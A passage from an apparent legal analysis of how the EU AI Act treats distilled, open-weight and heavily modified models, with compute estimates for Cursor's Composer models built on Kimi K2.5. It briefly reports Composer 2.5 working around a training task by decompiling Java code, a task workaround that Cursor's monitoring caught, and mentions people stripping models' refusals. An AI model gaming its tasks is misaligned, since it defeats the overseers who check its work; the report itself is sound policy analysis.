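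These disclosures are stronger evidence of collection than of capability. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the dispute, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how many the other companies trained on or how much their models improved. Fortune (2026) also questioned where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and leading developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

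Congress has so far treated distillation as a matter of theft and national security. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 5 August with sponsors from both parties, is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that the bill would require the executive branch to identify the foreign entities behind illegal distillation. This would protect the developer of the teacher model, but it would not require a lawful distiller to test whether its student was dangerous. A company can build a dangerous student without breaking anyone's terms of service.

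### Training on web text that AI has written

A distillation rule that presumes a model dangerous if it was trained on a leading model's output might cover almost every new model. The public web now contains a great deal of text from language models, and a developer that trains a model on web pages will include some of it without knowing which model wrote what.

The objection has some force against New York's original wording. A smaller model trained partly on web pages "uses" the output of larger models, and the definition didn't require the developer to know this. The conditions on cost and similar capability would have excluded most such models. But a developer that built an excellent small model for $10 million, mostly from human text, might still have had to argue about whether incidental frontier-model output in the training data made the model a distillate.

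Setting a minimum quantity of AI-written text would not solve the problem. If 5% of a 15-trillion-token web collection came from language models, a developer training on it would use 750 billion tokens of their output, from many different models and of very mixed quality. The distiller in the worked case used one billion tokens, all from one powerful teacher and selected for quality. A threshold low enough to cover the distiller would also cover the developer using web data, which learned much less from any single teacher.

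The developer's purpose better separates distillation from incidental training on model outputs in web text. Hacker and Holweg's wording covers models that a developer distils from another model or produces to mimic it, which excludes the incidental case. A rule could apply only to developers who collected outputs from an identifiable teacher model themselves or knowingly used a dataset that someone else had collected from one. Distillers usually know which teacher they used, and the developer of a closed teacher model may have account records that show it.

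The Commission's exemption for synthetic data depends on whether the data is public, which leaves a loophole. A company could have a teacher model write a billion tokens of solutions, publish them, and then train on them. Read literally, the annex would no longer require the company to count the compute used to generate the data. The uncounted compute is trivial for a small dataset, but at the scale of pre-training it could determine whether a model's total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A presumption based on deliberate distillation would not have this weakness, because publishing the solutions does not change why the company made them.

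## Open-weight derivatives

A company that distils a closed model usually leaves account records with that model's developer, but someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, leaves almost no trace. The developer can't see or stop what that person does with the copy, and can't recall the result if it turns out to be dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). If Moonshot deleted the files, existing copies would keep working.

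Someone who modifies an open-weight model has the whole model but may know little about the text it was trained on, the tests the developer ran or the weaknesses those tests revealed.

A licence gives the developer some control over derivatives. Willison quotes the licence of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model. It requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2", even if they use only a derivative. But Moonshot can enforce this only if it finds out that a product uses Kimi K2 or a derivative.

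### The open-source exemptions

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to businesses that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content because, as the European Commission points out, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data.

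A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and its developer publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. The developer also can't charge for the model. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or that require an additional licence above a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate safety restrictions and requirements to credit the author. The clause in Kimi K2's licence falls between these examples, because whether it applies depends on the size of the business, but it requires only credit. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek*, DeepSeek's R1 seems to meet the conditions in the Act's articles, although the recitals add further conditions.

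A modifier's documentation duties depend on how it releases its own model. Suppose a company retrains an ordinary open model, using 40% as much compute as the original training, and so becomes a provider. If it publishes the new weights on open terms, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary for the data it added. If it keeps the weights and sells access, it must also document the modification, even though its base model was open.

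A modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model can't use the exemptions. It has all the duties, including the Article 55 safety programme, even if it gives the model away. Some of these duties suit a public model badly. For example, protecting the weights from theft achieves little once anyone can download them.

The exemptions also make the one-third test harder to apply. An exempt developer doesn't have to record its training compute, even for the authorities, or include it in the information it must publish. If the developer doesn't volunteer the figure or enough detail to estimate it, a modifier must use the much lower replacement values.

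### Hobbyists and commercial activity

A person or company becomes a provider only if they place a model on the EU market. The Act defines this as supplying the model there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge.

A free upload can still be commercial, for instance if a consultancy gives away a fine-tuned model to attract clients. The European Commission lists a model's first upload to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and treats the uploader, not the repository, as the provider. It adds that its examples need to be assessed case by case in line with the Blue Guide, which ties commercial activity to a business context and so normally excludes occasional supplies by hobbyists. A student who uploads one fine-tune for fun is therefore probably not a provider, but someone who uploads a new model every week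 and earns money from sponsors is more likely to be one.

Most hobbyists are far below the compute threshold. If a good gaming graphics card performs 5 × 10^13 useful operations per second, it would take about 21 years to reach even the lowest replacement value, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The commercial condition matters more when a rule doesn't depend on how much compute the modifier used. On one reading of the guidelines, a person who merges two large models on a laptop becomes a provider, because the second model's training counts as part of the modification. A person who spends an evening removing a model's refusals would also become a provider under Hacker and Holweg's test. In both cases, a hobbyist might avoid a provider's duties only because they aren't engaged in any commercial activity.

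It protects the hobbyist but not the public, because a company may later build the hobbyist's model into a product. The Commission does not explain who the provider is if the hobbyist supplied the model non-commercially. The company would have placed a system on the market without having developed the model.

### Licences that exclude the EU

In one situation, the European Commission treats a company as a model's provider even if the company has not changed the model. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product that it sells in the EU, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market and normally treats the original developer as its provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU, including as part of products, the company that built the product becomes the provider instead.

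Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the European Union from the territory in which people may use them. Under such a licence, a firm in Singapore that builds one of these models into a customer-service product and sells it in France becomes the model's provider. It must then document a model it didn't train and summarise training content it has never seen. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but this firm hasn't modified the model, so the limit doesn't apply. The open-source exemptions don't apply either, because the licence doesn't allow everyone to use the model. If the model had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the firm would also take on the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

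The firm would also be breaking Tencent's licence, so a careful company would rarely be in this position unless it had negotiated separate terms.

Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, are less clear-cut. Meta does not license the models to people who live in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there, but it lets people in the EU use products that contain the models. An American company can therefore sell such a product in France without breaking the terms. Because Meta allows such sales, it has probably not excluded the EU market in the way the Commission requires, and it would remain the provider.

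The European Commission wrote the rule to ensure that every general-purpose model in use in the EU complies with the Act. A company takes on the duties because it brought the model into the EU, even though it may understand the model less well than anyone else in the supply chain. The Commission gives a different reason for the one-third test, which concerns what the original developer can foresee.

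The rule covers only companies that build a model into a system. If the Singapore firm instead fine-tuned the Tencent model lightly and offered the new weights for download in France, the modification would fall below the one-third threshold. Tencent could rely on its exclusion, so the derivative might have no provider.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI programming tool, is an actual example of a modifier well above the one-third threshold. In March 2026 it released a programming model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Dataconomy reproduces a post in which a user identified the connection to Kimi and suggested that Cursor should at least have renamed the model's identifier. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed the origin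 after users pressed it for an explanation.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base. TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot* reports that Moonshot confirmed on X an authorised commercial partnership between the two companies. Permission to use Moonshot's model doesn't mean that Cursor trained its own on Moonshot's behalf, so Cursor counts as a modifier.

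In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's researchers describe two stages of training. They first continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning to realistic programming tasks. If these stages took three quarters of the total compute,

C(modification) / C(base) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

This is nine times the Commission's threshold. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same version of Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* puts Cursor's share at 85%, which makes the ratio about 5.7.

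These shares are rounded company figures, and Cursor has not explained exactly what it counted. For an ordinary base model, the one-third test counts only operations that directly update the parameters, which may exclude much of the compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. But Composer 2 would fall below the one-third threshold only if less than a ninth of Cursor's compute counted.

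Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. With the companies' shares, this gives:

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's share of the total | 25% | 15% |
| Compute added by Cursor (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Total compute (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |

Kimi K2.5 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the Act does not presume that it has high-impact capabilities, and Cursor has no presumption to inherit from it. But both Composer models are above that threshold. If Cursor supplies them in the EU, it is their provider, and the presumption applies to them directly. Cursor's added compute alone would be enough to trigger it.

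Composer 2's total would be below the threshold only if Kimi K2.5 had taken less than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is very unlikely. Moonshot's paper *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training on about 15 trillion tokens on top of the earlier Kimi K2. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so this stage alone took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the Commission had designated Kimi K2.5 as a systemic-risk model, Cursor would have the same duties, and the Commission's presumption about modified models would also apply. The main difference is that Moonshot would also have had to assess the base model, and Cursor might have been able to use the results. As things stand, Cursor is the first company in the chain that has to assess systemic risk.

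Cursor could argue that its models are not general-purpose, but the argument would probably fail unless tests showed that Composer 2 had lost most of the broad abilities of the model Cursor started from. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls Composer 2 a "specialized model", and the Commission excludes models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. But software engineering is a much wider field than transcription, and the Commission counts code as text. Composer 2 can also answer questions, write plans and search the web.

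Cursor's results also support the Commission's view that an original developer can't foresee what such a large modification will do. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 improved both in its average score and in its best score over several attempts at each task. The researchers conclude that the training helped the model reach correct solutions it had previously missed, rather than just making it choose the right one more often. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes unwanted behaviour that appeared during training. In one case, the model worked around a task by decompiling Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found this with its own monitoring tools, and Moonshot had no way of seeing it.

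At the other extreme, DeepSeek made a 32-billion-parameter student of R1 by fine-tuning an open Qwen model from Alibaba. The fine-tuning took an estimated 8 × 10^20 FLOP, about one fortieth of even the lowest replacement value. Despite the model's strong mathematics scores, DeepSeek would therefore not normally become its provider under the one-third test.

### Open models above 10^25 FLOP

Most of the leading open models for which Epoch AI gives compute estimates in 2026 are below the threshold. The models in the table below that exceed the threshold come from an older Epoch AI list, with data up to mid-2025.

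| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10^24 | No |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 4.4 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.2 × 10^24 | No |

It is less clear whether two larger models from 2026 exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 104 billion active parameters, so the model exceeds the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. It is probably above the threshold, because Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5 implies about 30 trillion tokens, and the same amount would put Kimi K3 at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters according to The Decoder, could be on either side. It would need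 about 34 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

A model below the threshold can still be capable. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and GPT-5 scores 150, although Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used more than ten times as much training compute. A Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities are possible with less compute.

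This gives modifiers some odd incentives. A company that modifies Kimi K2.5 with 2 × 10^24 FLOP uses slightly more than a third of the original compute, so it has only the ordinary duties. It could use up to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP before the total reached 10^25. A company that modified the older Llama 3.1 405B with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP would have the full safety duties, because that model is already above the threshold. The first company might well end up with the more capable model.

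It is hard to tell which developers of open models have notified the European Commission. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, according to its *Article 52* page, but no list appears to have been published yet. Without one, a modifier may have to estimate whether its base model is a systemic-risk model.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice. The first list of signatories, published that August, included OpenAI but not Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai. A company can comply with Article 55 without signing, so its absence from the list doesn't show that it has broken the law. But if a signatory's model falls under Article 55, a modifier can expect the original developer to have followed a known procedure.

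### Older base models with newer derivatives

Meta and Nvidia released the two models at the top of the table before 2 August 2025, so they have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extension covers a model throughout its lifecycle, including later work by its own developer. If Meta retrained Llama 3.1 405B in 2026, the result would normally count as the same model and keep the same deadline. Another company that did the same work and crossed the one-third threshold would get no extension.

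The threshold for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 5 trillion tokens of further training. A company that crossed it before Meta's deadline might get little help from Meta in assessing the model. The European Commission also does not require developers of older models to retrain them or make them unlearn data if this is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. The modifier may therefore never get some of the information it needs.

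Almost all derivatives of these models use far less compute. Their makers are not providers, so any duty to consider the risks falls on the original developer, who doesn't have to comply until August 2027. If someone fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on security reports in November 2026, there may be no one with an enforceable duty under Article 55 to consider how such fine-tuning changes the risk.

It is unclear whether Moonshot has until August 2027 to document Kimi K2.5. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026 but developed it from Kimi K2, whose release Willison dates to July 2025, just before the cut-off. If K2.5 is part of K2's lifecycle, the extension applies. If the 15 trillion additional tokens were a new large pre-training run, K2.5 is a new model and the extension doesn't apply. The Commission defines such a run as the foundational one that builds a model's general capabilities, and the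 additional training took about half of K2.5's total compute. Cursor gets no extension either way, because it is a different company and released Composer 2 in 2026.

### Whether open modifiers should inherit duties

One argument against giving open-source modifiers a provider's duties is that it would discourage open sharing. Thousands of people, often unpaid, adapt the same models and share the results. If they needed a lawyer and a safety team before uploading anything, many would stop sharing or would offer their models only through paid services, where outsiders can't examine them. The European Commission accepts part of this argument, since it justifies the open-source exemptions by citing the transparency of open models and their benefits for research and innovation.

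Openness also weakens one of the reasons for a presumption. The law shifts the burden to developers partly because they have the model and the regulator doesn't. With an open derivative, the AI Office can download the weights and run its own tests, and so can any university with enough computing power. The modifier may know no more about the base model than these outside testers do.

But the regulator has to know which of thousands of uploads to test, and by the time it finds a dangerous one, other people have copies. The developer of a closed model can restrict access after missing a risk, but an open model has to be assessed before it is uploaded, when only the modifier can do it. This is the main safety argument for inherited duties, and it gets stronger as open models improve. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, open-weight models are only 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in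 cyber capabilities. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss more dangerous and got modest results in cybersecurity, but that was one model in 2025.

Few of the open-source objections apply to a company like Cursor. It could pay for three times its base model's training compute, and it sells access to Composer by the token, so a regulator can't download the model. It also knows much more about Composer than Moonshot does. The Commission's test leads to a reasonable result in this case.

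The test works less well for someone who removes the refusals from a very capable open model and uploads the result anonymously. This person may increase the danger more than Cursor did, but a legal duty on them would be nearly impossible to enforce. The burden is better placed on the original developer, before release. The developer can't monitor derivatives, but it can predict that somebody will remove the refusals and test its own model without them, as SB 1047 would in effect have required.

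## Whether the original developer's rebuttal carries over

A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can try to persuade the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. It may succeed, fail or never try. If another company then retrains the model heavily and sells the result, neither the Act nor the guidelines directly state how the earlier outcome affects that company, but their wording answers much of the question.

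### How a provider contests the presumption

Under Article 52(2), a provider presents its arguments with its notification. It must show that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. In section 2.3.3 of its guidelines, the European Commission allows two arguments. The provider can argue that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models, which would also rule out systemic risk as the Act defines it. Or it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite having such capabilities. It can't rely on safeguards for this, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that its provider must keep assessing.

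The main evidence is benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission strongly advises providers to add other relevant details, such as the number of parameters and how they prepared the training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

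The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides, and neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that it gave substantially incomplete or incorrect information. The Commission may then reverse its decision.

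The Commission has been able to decide on rebuttals since August 2025, but no decision appears to have become public by early December 2026. Unpublished decisions may exist, since Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out procedures for evaluating models and fining providers, but none for rebuttals.

The Commission's first formal enforcement step, its information requests of August 2026, doesn't appear to have concerned rebuttals either. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one group of requests about safety and security and another about copyright and summaries of training data.

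Rebuttals may become more common as training gets cheaper. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. If many more companies use over 10^25 FLOP to train models well behind the best, they will have good reason to contest the presumption, and other companies will modify those models.

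### If the original developer never contested

Suppose Meta never contests the classification of Llama 3.1 405B, and another company retrains it with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than a third of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original, so the company normally becomes the provider of the new version. The guidelines presume that this version has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission.

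The company can contest the presumption for its own version. Article 52(2) gives this right to the provider of any model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and the European Commission classifies the modified model under that provision. The guidelines don't address whether Meta's silence counts against the company. It shouldn't count for much, because a developer may stay silent for reasons unrelated to capability. It may already run the safety tests the Act requires, and arguing that its model lags behind its rivals' would be bad publicity.

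The company may even have an opportunity that Meta lacks. Under Article 52, a developer presents its arguments with its notification, and the separate reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated. A developer that made no arguments, or whose arguments failed, has no express right to try again, even if its model has since fallen far behind. The modifier files a new notification, so the Commission would compare its version with the best models of late 2026, not those of 2024.

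The amount of training compute would still count against the modifier. Its version took 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total to train, over five times the threshold, and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds it. Further training always adds to the total, so on this factor a derivative is always harder to defend than its base model, even if the training made it worse at most tasks.

A modifier must notify within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the one-third line, which may be before training begins. In that case, it would have to forecast how capable the finished model will be. An original developer can forecast from smaller models that it trained in the same way, but a modifier may have nothing comparable.

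### If the Commission accepted the rebuttal

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission accepts the developer's argument that the model is well behind the best models. Another company then trains the model on 5 trillion more tokens, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the original compute.

The guidelines presume that a modified model has high-impact capabilities if its base "has been classified" as a systemic-risk model. The better reading is that this presumption lapses once the European Commission accepts a rebuttal on the ground of capability, although "has been classified" could, very literally, include a model that was classified only until then. The Commission says that a model is "no longer classified" after it accepts the rebuttal. It also says that the modified version is presumed to have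 high-impact capabilities "as well", which implies that the base has them. A footnote likewise refers to modifying a model "with high-impact capabilities".

That doesn't help the company, because the Act's own presumption applies to the new version. The cumulative count includes the training behind reused weights, so the total is

1.5 × 10^25 + 6 × 10^24 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This result does not depend on the figures chosen. A developer that had to rebut the compute presumption must have trained its model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and any version built on those weights starts above the threshold. As long as the threshold stays where it is, a modifier that has become a provider must notify the Commission and make its own case, even if the original developer's rebuttal was accepted.

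The presumption can disappear if the base was a smaller model whose designation the Commission withdrew after a reassessment. If a modifier then becomes a provider but the total compute stays below 10^25 FLOP, neither presumption applies. The modifier would have only the ordinary duties unless the new version actually matched the most advanced models or the Commission designated it.

The original developer would face fewer immediate duties if it did the same retraining itself. The Commission would regard the result as the same model, so its acceptance of the rebuttal would remain in force. The developer would probably have to notify the Commission again, since a 40% increase in compute is likely to be a substantial change in the facts. But its safety duties would not return unless the Commission reversed its decision, whereas the outside company would have those duties from the start, even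 if it produced identical weights.

An accepted rebuttal can also hurt a modifier that can't find out or estimate the base model's compute. For such modifiers, the Commission uses a replacement threshold, which is a hundred times lower if the base model is not a systemic-risk model. Once the Commission has accepted the rebuttal, the modifier can therefore become a provider with much less compute. This looks like an oversight, since a successful rebuttal is a reason to worry less about models derived from the base model.

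A modifier may not know that there was a rebuttal. Even once the Commission publishes its list of systemic-risk models, a model could be missing from it because it never reached the threshold, because its developer failed to notify the Commission, or because the Commission accepted the developer's rebuttal.

### If the Commission rejected it and the modifier removed something

A rejection of the original developer's rebuttal confirms that the base model is a systemic-risk model. It doesn't decide whether a version retrained by someone else still is one, so the new provider can present its own arguments under Article 52(2). But the new provider starts from a weaker position because the original developer's rebuttal failed, and it has to show what has changed.

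How a company should contest the presumption depends on what it removed from the model. A company that turns a systemic-risk model into a tool that can only translate no longer has a general-purpose model, so it can argue that the rules don't apply at all, with a rebuttal as a fallback. If the modified model can still do many kinds of work but has become clearly worse than the best models at most of them, the company can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Both arguments rest on tests the company can run on its finished model.

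The case is harder when the modifier removes one dangerous body of knowledge and leaves everything else intact, for example by making a leading model forget how to culture and spread pathogens. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention that making a model forget chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge could affect its status as a systemic-risk model, but they don't examine when it would. The European Commission, however, refuses to consider mitigations. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists filtering the training data as an example of a safety mitigation, so the Commission could well count deliberate forgetting as one too.

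A model that has truly lost the knowledge is less capable, whereas a model that only refuses to share it still has the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning may make it available again. That is a good reason to treat the two differently. A modifier that wanted the Commission to do so would have to show that the knowledge stayed lost when testers tried to restore it, for example by fine-tuning the model on a modest amount of biology text.

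Even then the rebuttal would probably fail. The model would still match the most advanced models at programming, mathematics and planning, so it would still have high-impact capabilities. The modifier would have to rely on the second line of argument and show that no systemic risk remained, including from cyberattacks or loss of control. The model's loss of knowledge would help the modifier more after classification, when the modifier has to show under Article 55 that the model's remaining risks are acceptable.

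Few companies will face this problem. Making a model forget something usually takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it, so whoever does it is normally not a provider and has no presumption to rebut. The rebuttal matters for a company that retrains a model heavily for some other purpose and removes the knowledge while doing so.

### If a small modification raises capability

Suppose the Rotterdam firm's two weeks of training turn out to make its assistant far better than the base model at breaking into networks. The firm used 1/15,000 of the original compute, so it normally doesn't count as a provider and doesn't have to notify the Commission. The base model is a systemic-risk model that the original developer must keep assessing, but the developer may never hear of the assistant.

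Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original developer anything. The law firm still reads the guidelines as implying that the original developer remains responsible for compliance when a modification falls below the threshold. This reading goes further than the guidelines' text, which excludes other companies' modifications from a model's lifecycle.

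Orrick also suggests, citing the Blue Guide, that responsibility moves to a modifier that sells the model under its own name, as the Rotterdam firm does. But the guidelines say that a modifier becomes the provider "only if" its work significantly changes the model, and a new name alone does not change the model.

The original developer may still have to act if it finds out about the modification. Signatories to the European Commission's Code must monitor how people use their models after release, for instance by watching software repositories and public forums. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One ground for an update under the Code is that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, which may be true if a stranger can make the model much better at hacking in two weeks. The report would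 concern the base model, but the Commission would learn about the assistant from it.

If the Commission has accepted a rebuttal for the base model, the original developer no longer has to assess systemic risk, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the acceptance change. The guidelines don't specify whether another firm's modified version can change those facts. If the developer had claimed that the model was weak at hacking, and two weeks of training by a modifier showed otherwise, the developer's information was arguably incomplete from the start. But the claim could still be true if the new skill came from the modifier's own data.

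The Commission's remaining option is designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting. The complaints channel for businesses that build on a model is less useful here because, according to the European Commission's page on it, it covers only breaches by a model's provider. A bank worried about the assistant could not easily use the channel if the assistant has no provider.

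Designation would run into the same problem, because the duties it triggers fall on a provider. The Commission would first have to find that the firm had become a provider because its training significantly changed the assistant's capabilities or systemic risk. It could do this because the one-third test is only indicative. But as soon as the firm counted as a provider, the Act's presumption would apply, and the firm would already have missed its notification deadline. A fair regulator would give it time to comply before considering a fine.

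### Should a rebuttal carry over?

The main argument for carrying over an accepted rebuttal is that it saves work. The original developer has tested the model and the Commission has examined the results, and a modifier would otherwise have to repeat much of this to reach the same conclusion. The original developer also holds evidence that the modifier can't recreate, such as records of its training data and results from smaller models trained along the way.

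However, the evidence the Commission accepted was about the original model, not the modified one. Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model showed that the model was weak at mathematics because it had received little reinforcement learning. A modifier that added that training would remove the basis for the Commission's decision. DeepSeek's R1 shows how large the effect of such training can be.

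The saving is also smaller than it first appears. Testing capabilities for a rebuttal costs much less than the full safety programme under Article 55. Suppose a modifier gives a model with 400 billion parameters 10,000 questions and it writes 5,000 tokens in answer to each. That takes about

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^7) = 4 × 10^19 FLOP

At $2.50 for a chip-hour that yields 1.5 × 10^18 useful operations, retesting the model costs about $70, or perhaps $700 if the chips work at a tenth of that efficiency. Tests in which a model works on long projects cost more. But if the base model took more than 10^25 FLOP, a modifier that meets the one-third test has used at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $5.6 million at the same price, so it can afford to test its model again.

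The case for carrying over a rebuttal would be much stronger if the law made thousands of small modifiers into providers, as Hacker and Holweg's approach might. Under the Commission's test, those firms have nothing to rebut. The few companies that do have to rebut the presumption have changed their models a great deal, and the decision on the original model is least informative about models like theirs. It seems right that they should have to file their own arguments, provided they can use the original developer's evidence where it is still relevant.

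### What a modifier can obtain

A modifier has no general right to see that evidence. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the information a developer must give businesses that build on its model includes the model's intended tasks, technical design and training data. The FAQ does not list evaluation results or training compute. The table shows where a modifier could find the material for a rebuttal.

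| Evidence | Where a modifier can get it |
|---|---|
| Test results for the modified model | From its own tests |
| Test results for the base model | From its own tests, if it has the weights |
| Architecture and number of parameters | From the required documentation |
| Type, origin and preparation of the training data | From the required documentation, in general terms |
| Training compute | From the developer, if it chooses to share the figure, or from an estimate |
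| Forecasts based on smaller models | From the developer, if it agrees |
| The Commission's reasons for accepting or rejecting a rebuttal | From the developer, if it agrees |

Developers that have signed the Code's transparency chapter generally provide the documentation within 14 days of a request, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. The modifier has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that it will cross the one-third threshold. Even if it requests the documents that same day, they may not arrive until the day its arguments are due.

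A developer whose rebuttal is accepted can use the open-source exemptions if its licence and release meet the conditions, and could then stop supplying the documentation.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's Code helps modifiers a little. In it, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with modifiers, which may include agreements to share information about risks. But this commitment is in a recital and gives modifiers no right to any document. Signatories must also publish summaries of their safety reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they can remove sensitive details. The full reports go to the AI Office.

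A modifier might get better access to the original developer's test results if the European Commission tried to fine it. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, a provider that receives preliminary findings can have outside lawyers and technical experts inspect the unredacted case file, with limited exceptions. If the file contained the test results, those lawyers and experts could use them in the provider's defence, but couldn't pass them to the provider or use them for an unrelated notification.

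A contract is the more practical solution. Orrick advises developers to require companies that modify their models to submit reports and allow audits. A modifier could likewise ask the developer for the base model's test results, the amount of compute used to train it and a copy of any decision on a rebuttal. Cursor, which had a commercial partnership covering Kimi K2.5, would find this much easier to negotiate than someone who had downloaded the weights from a public website.

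### Relying on another provider's assessment

The European Commission's Code lets signatories reuse some earlier safety work, but these rules concern the duties under Article 55, not the rebuttal. A signatory doesn't have to repeat any parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments" that are still appropriate. It is unclear whether this covers another company's work, because the modified model is legally a new model and so, strictly, has no previous assessments. Under a more broadly worded recital in the Code, signatories need not duplicate assessments that still fit the model's risks. This would let a modifier use the original developer's results if it could explain why they still applied.

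The Code also has a special category for a "similarly safe or safer model", which a signatory compares with a "safe reference model". The signatory must justify both labels in its report to the AI Office. In return, it can skip some of the work:

- giving outside evaluators free access to the model after release
- updating its report every six months if the model is among its most capable
- publishing a summary of its report

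*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, adds that such a signatory may also skip independent external evaluation before release. It describes the reference model as one already shown to comply with the Code. The measures that grant these exemptions don't explicitly require the same company to have made both models, so a modifier could try to use its base model as the reference.

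Relying on the original developer's rebuttal would work best for a company that had narrowed a model. If its version scored no higher than the base model on tests of dangerous capabilities and created no new way to cause harm, the company could avoid part of the cost of complying with Article 55. A company that had made its version more capable would have a much weaker claim. Either company would need to know enough about the base model to justify the comparison.

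The category is little help to modifiers of a model whose developer has won a rebuttal. If the Commission accepted the rebuttal before release, the developer may never have completed the Code's risk process. The modifier would then have no compliant reference model, even though the Commission had judged the base model less capable than the leading models. It would have to do the full assessment or win its own rebuttal.

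### Approving changes in advance

The Act already has a rule for systems that change after they have been assessed. Some high-risk AI systems keep learning while people use them, and a new conformity assessment after every update would be impractical. Under Article 43(4), which Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss, a change therefore doesn't count as a substantial modification, and needs no new assessment, if the provider determined it in advance, described it in its technical documentation and included it in the initial assessment.

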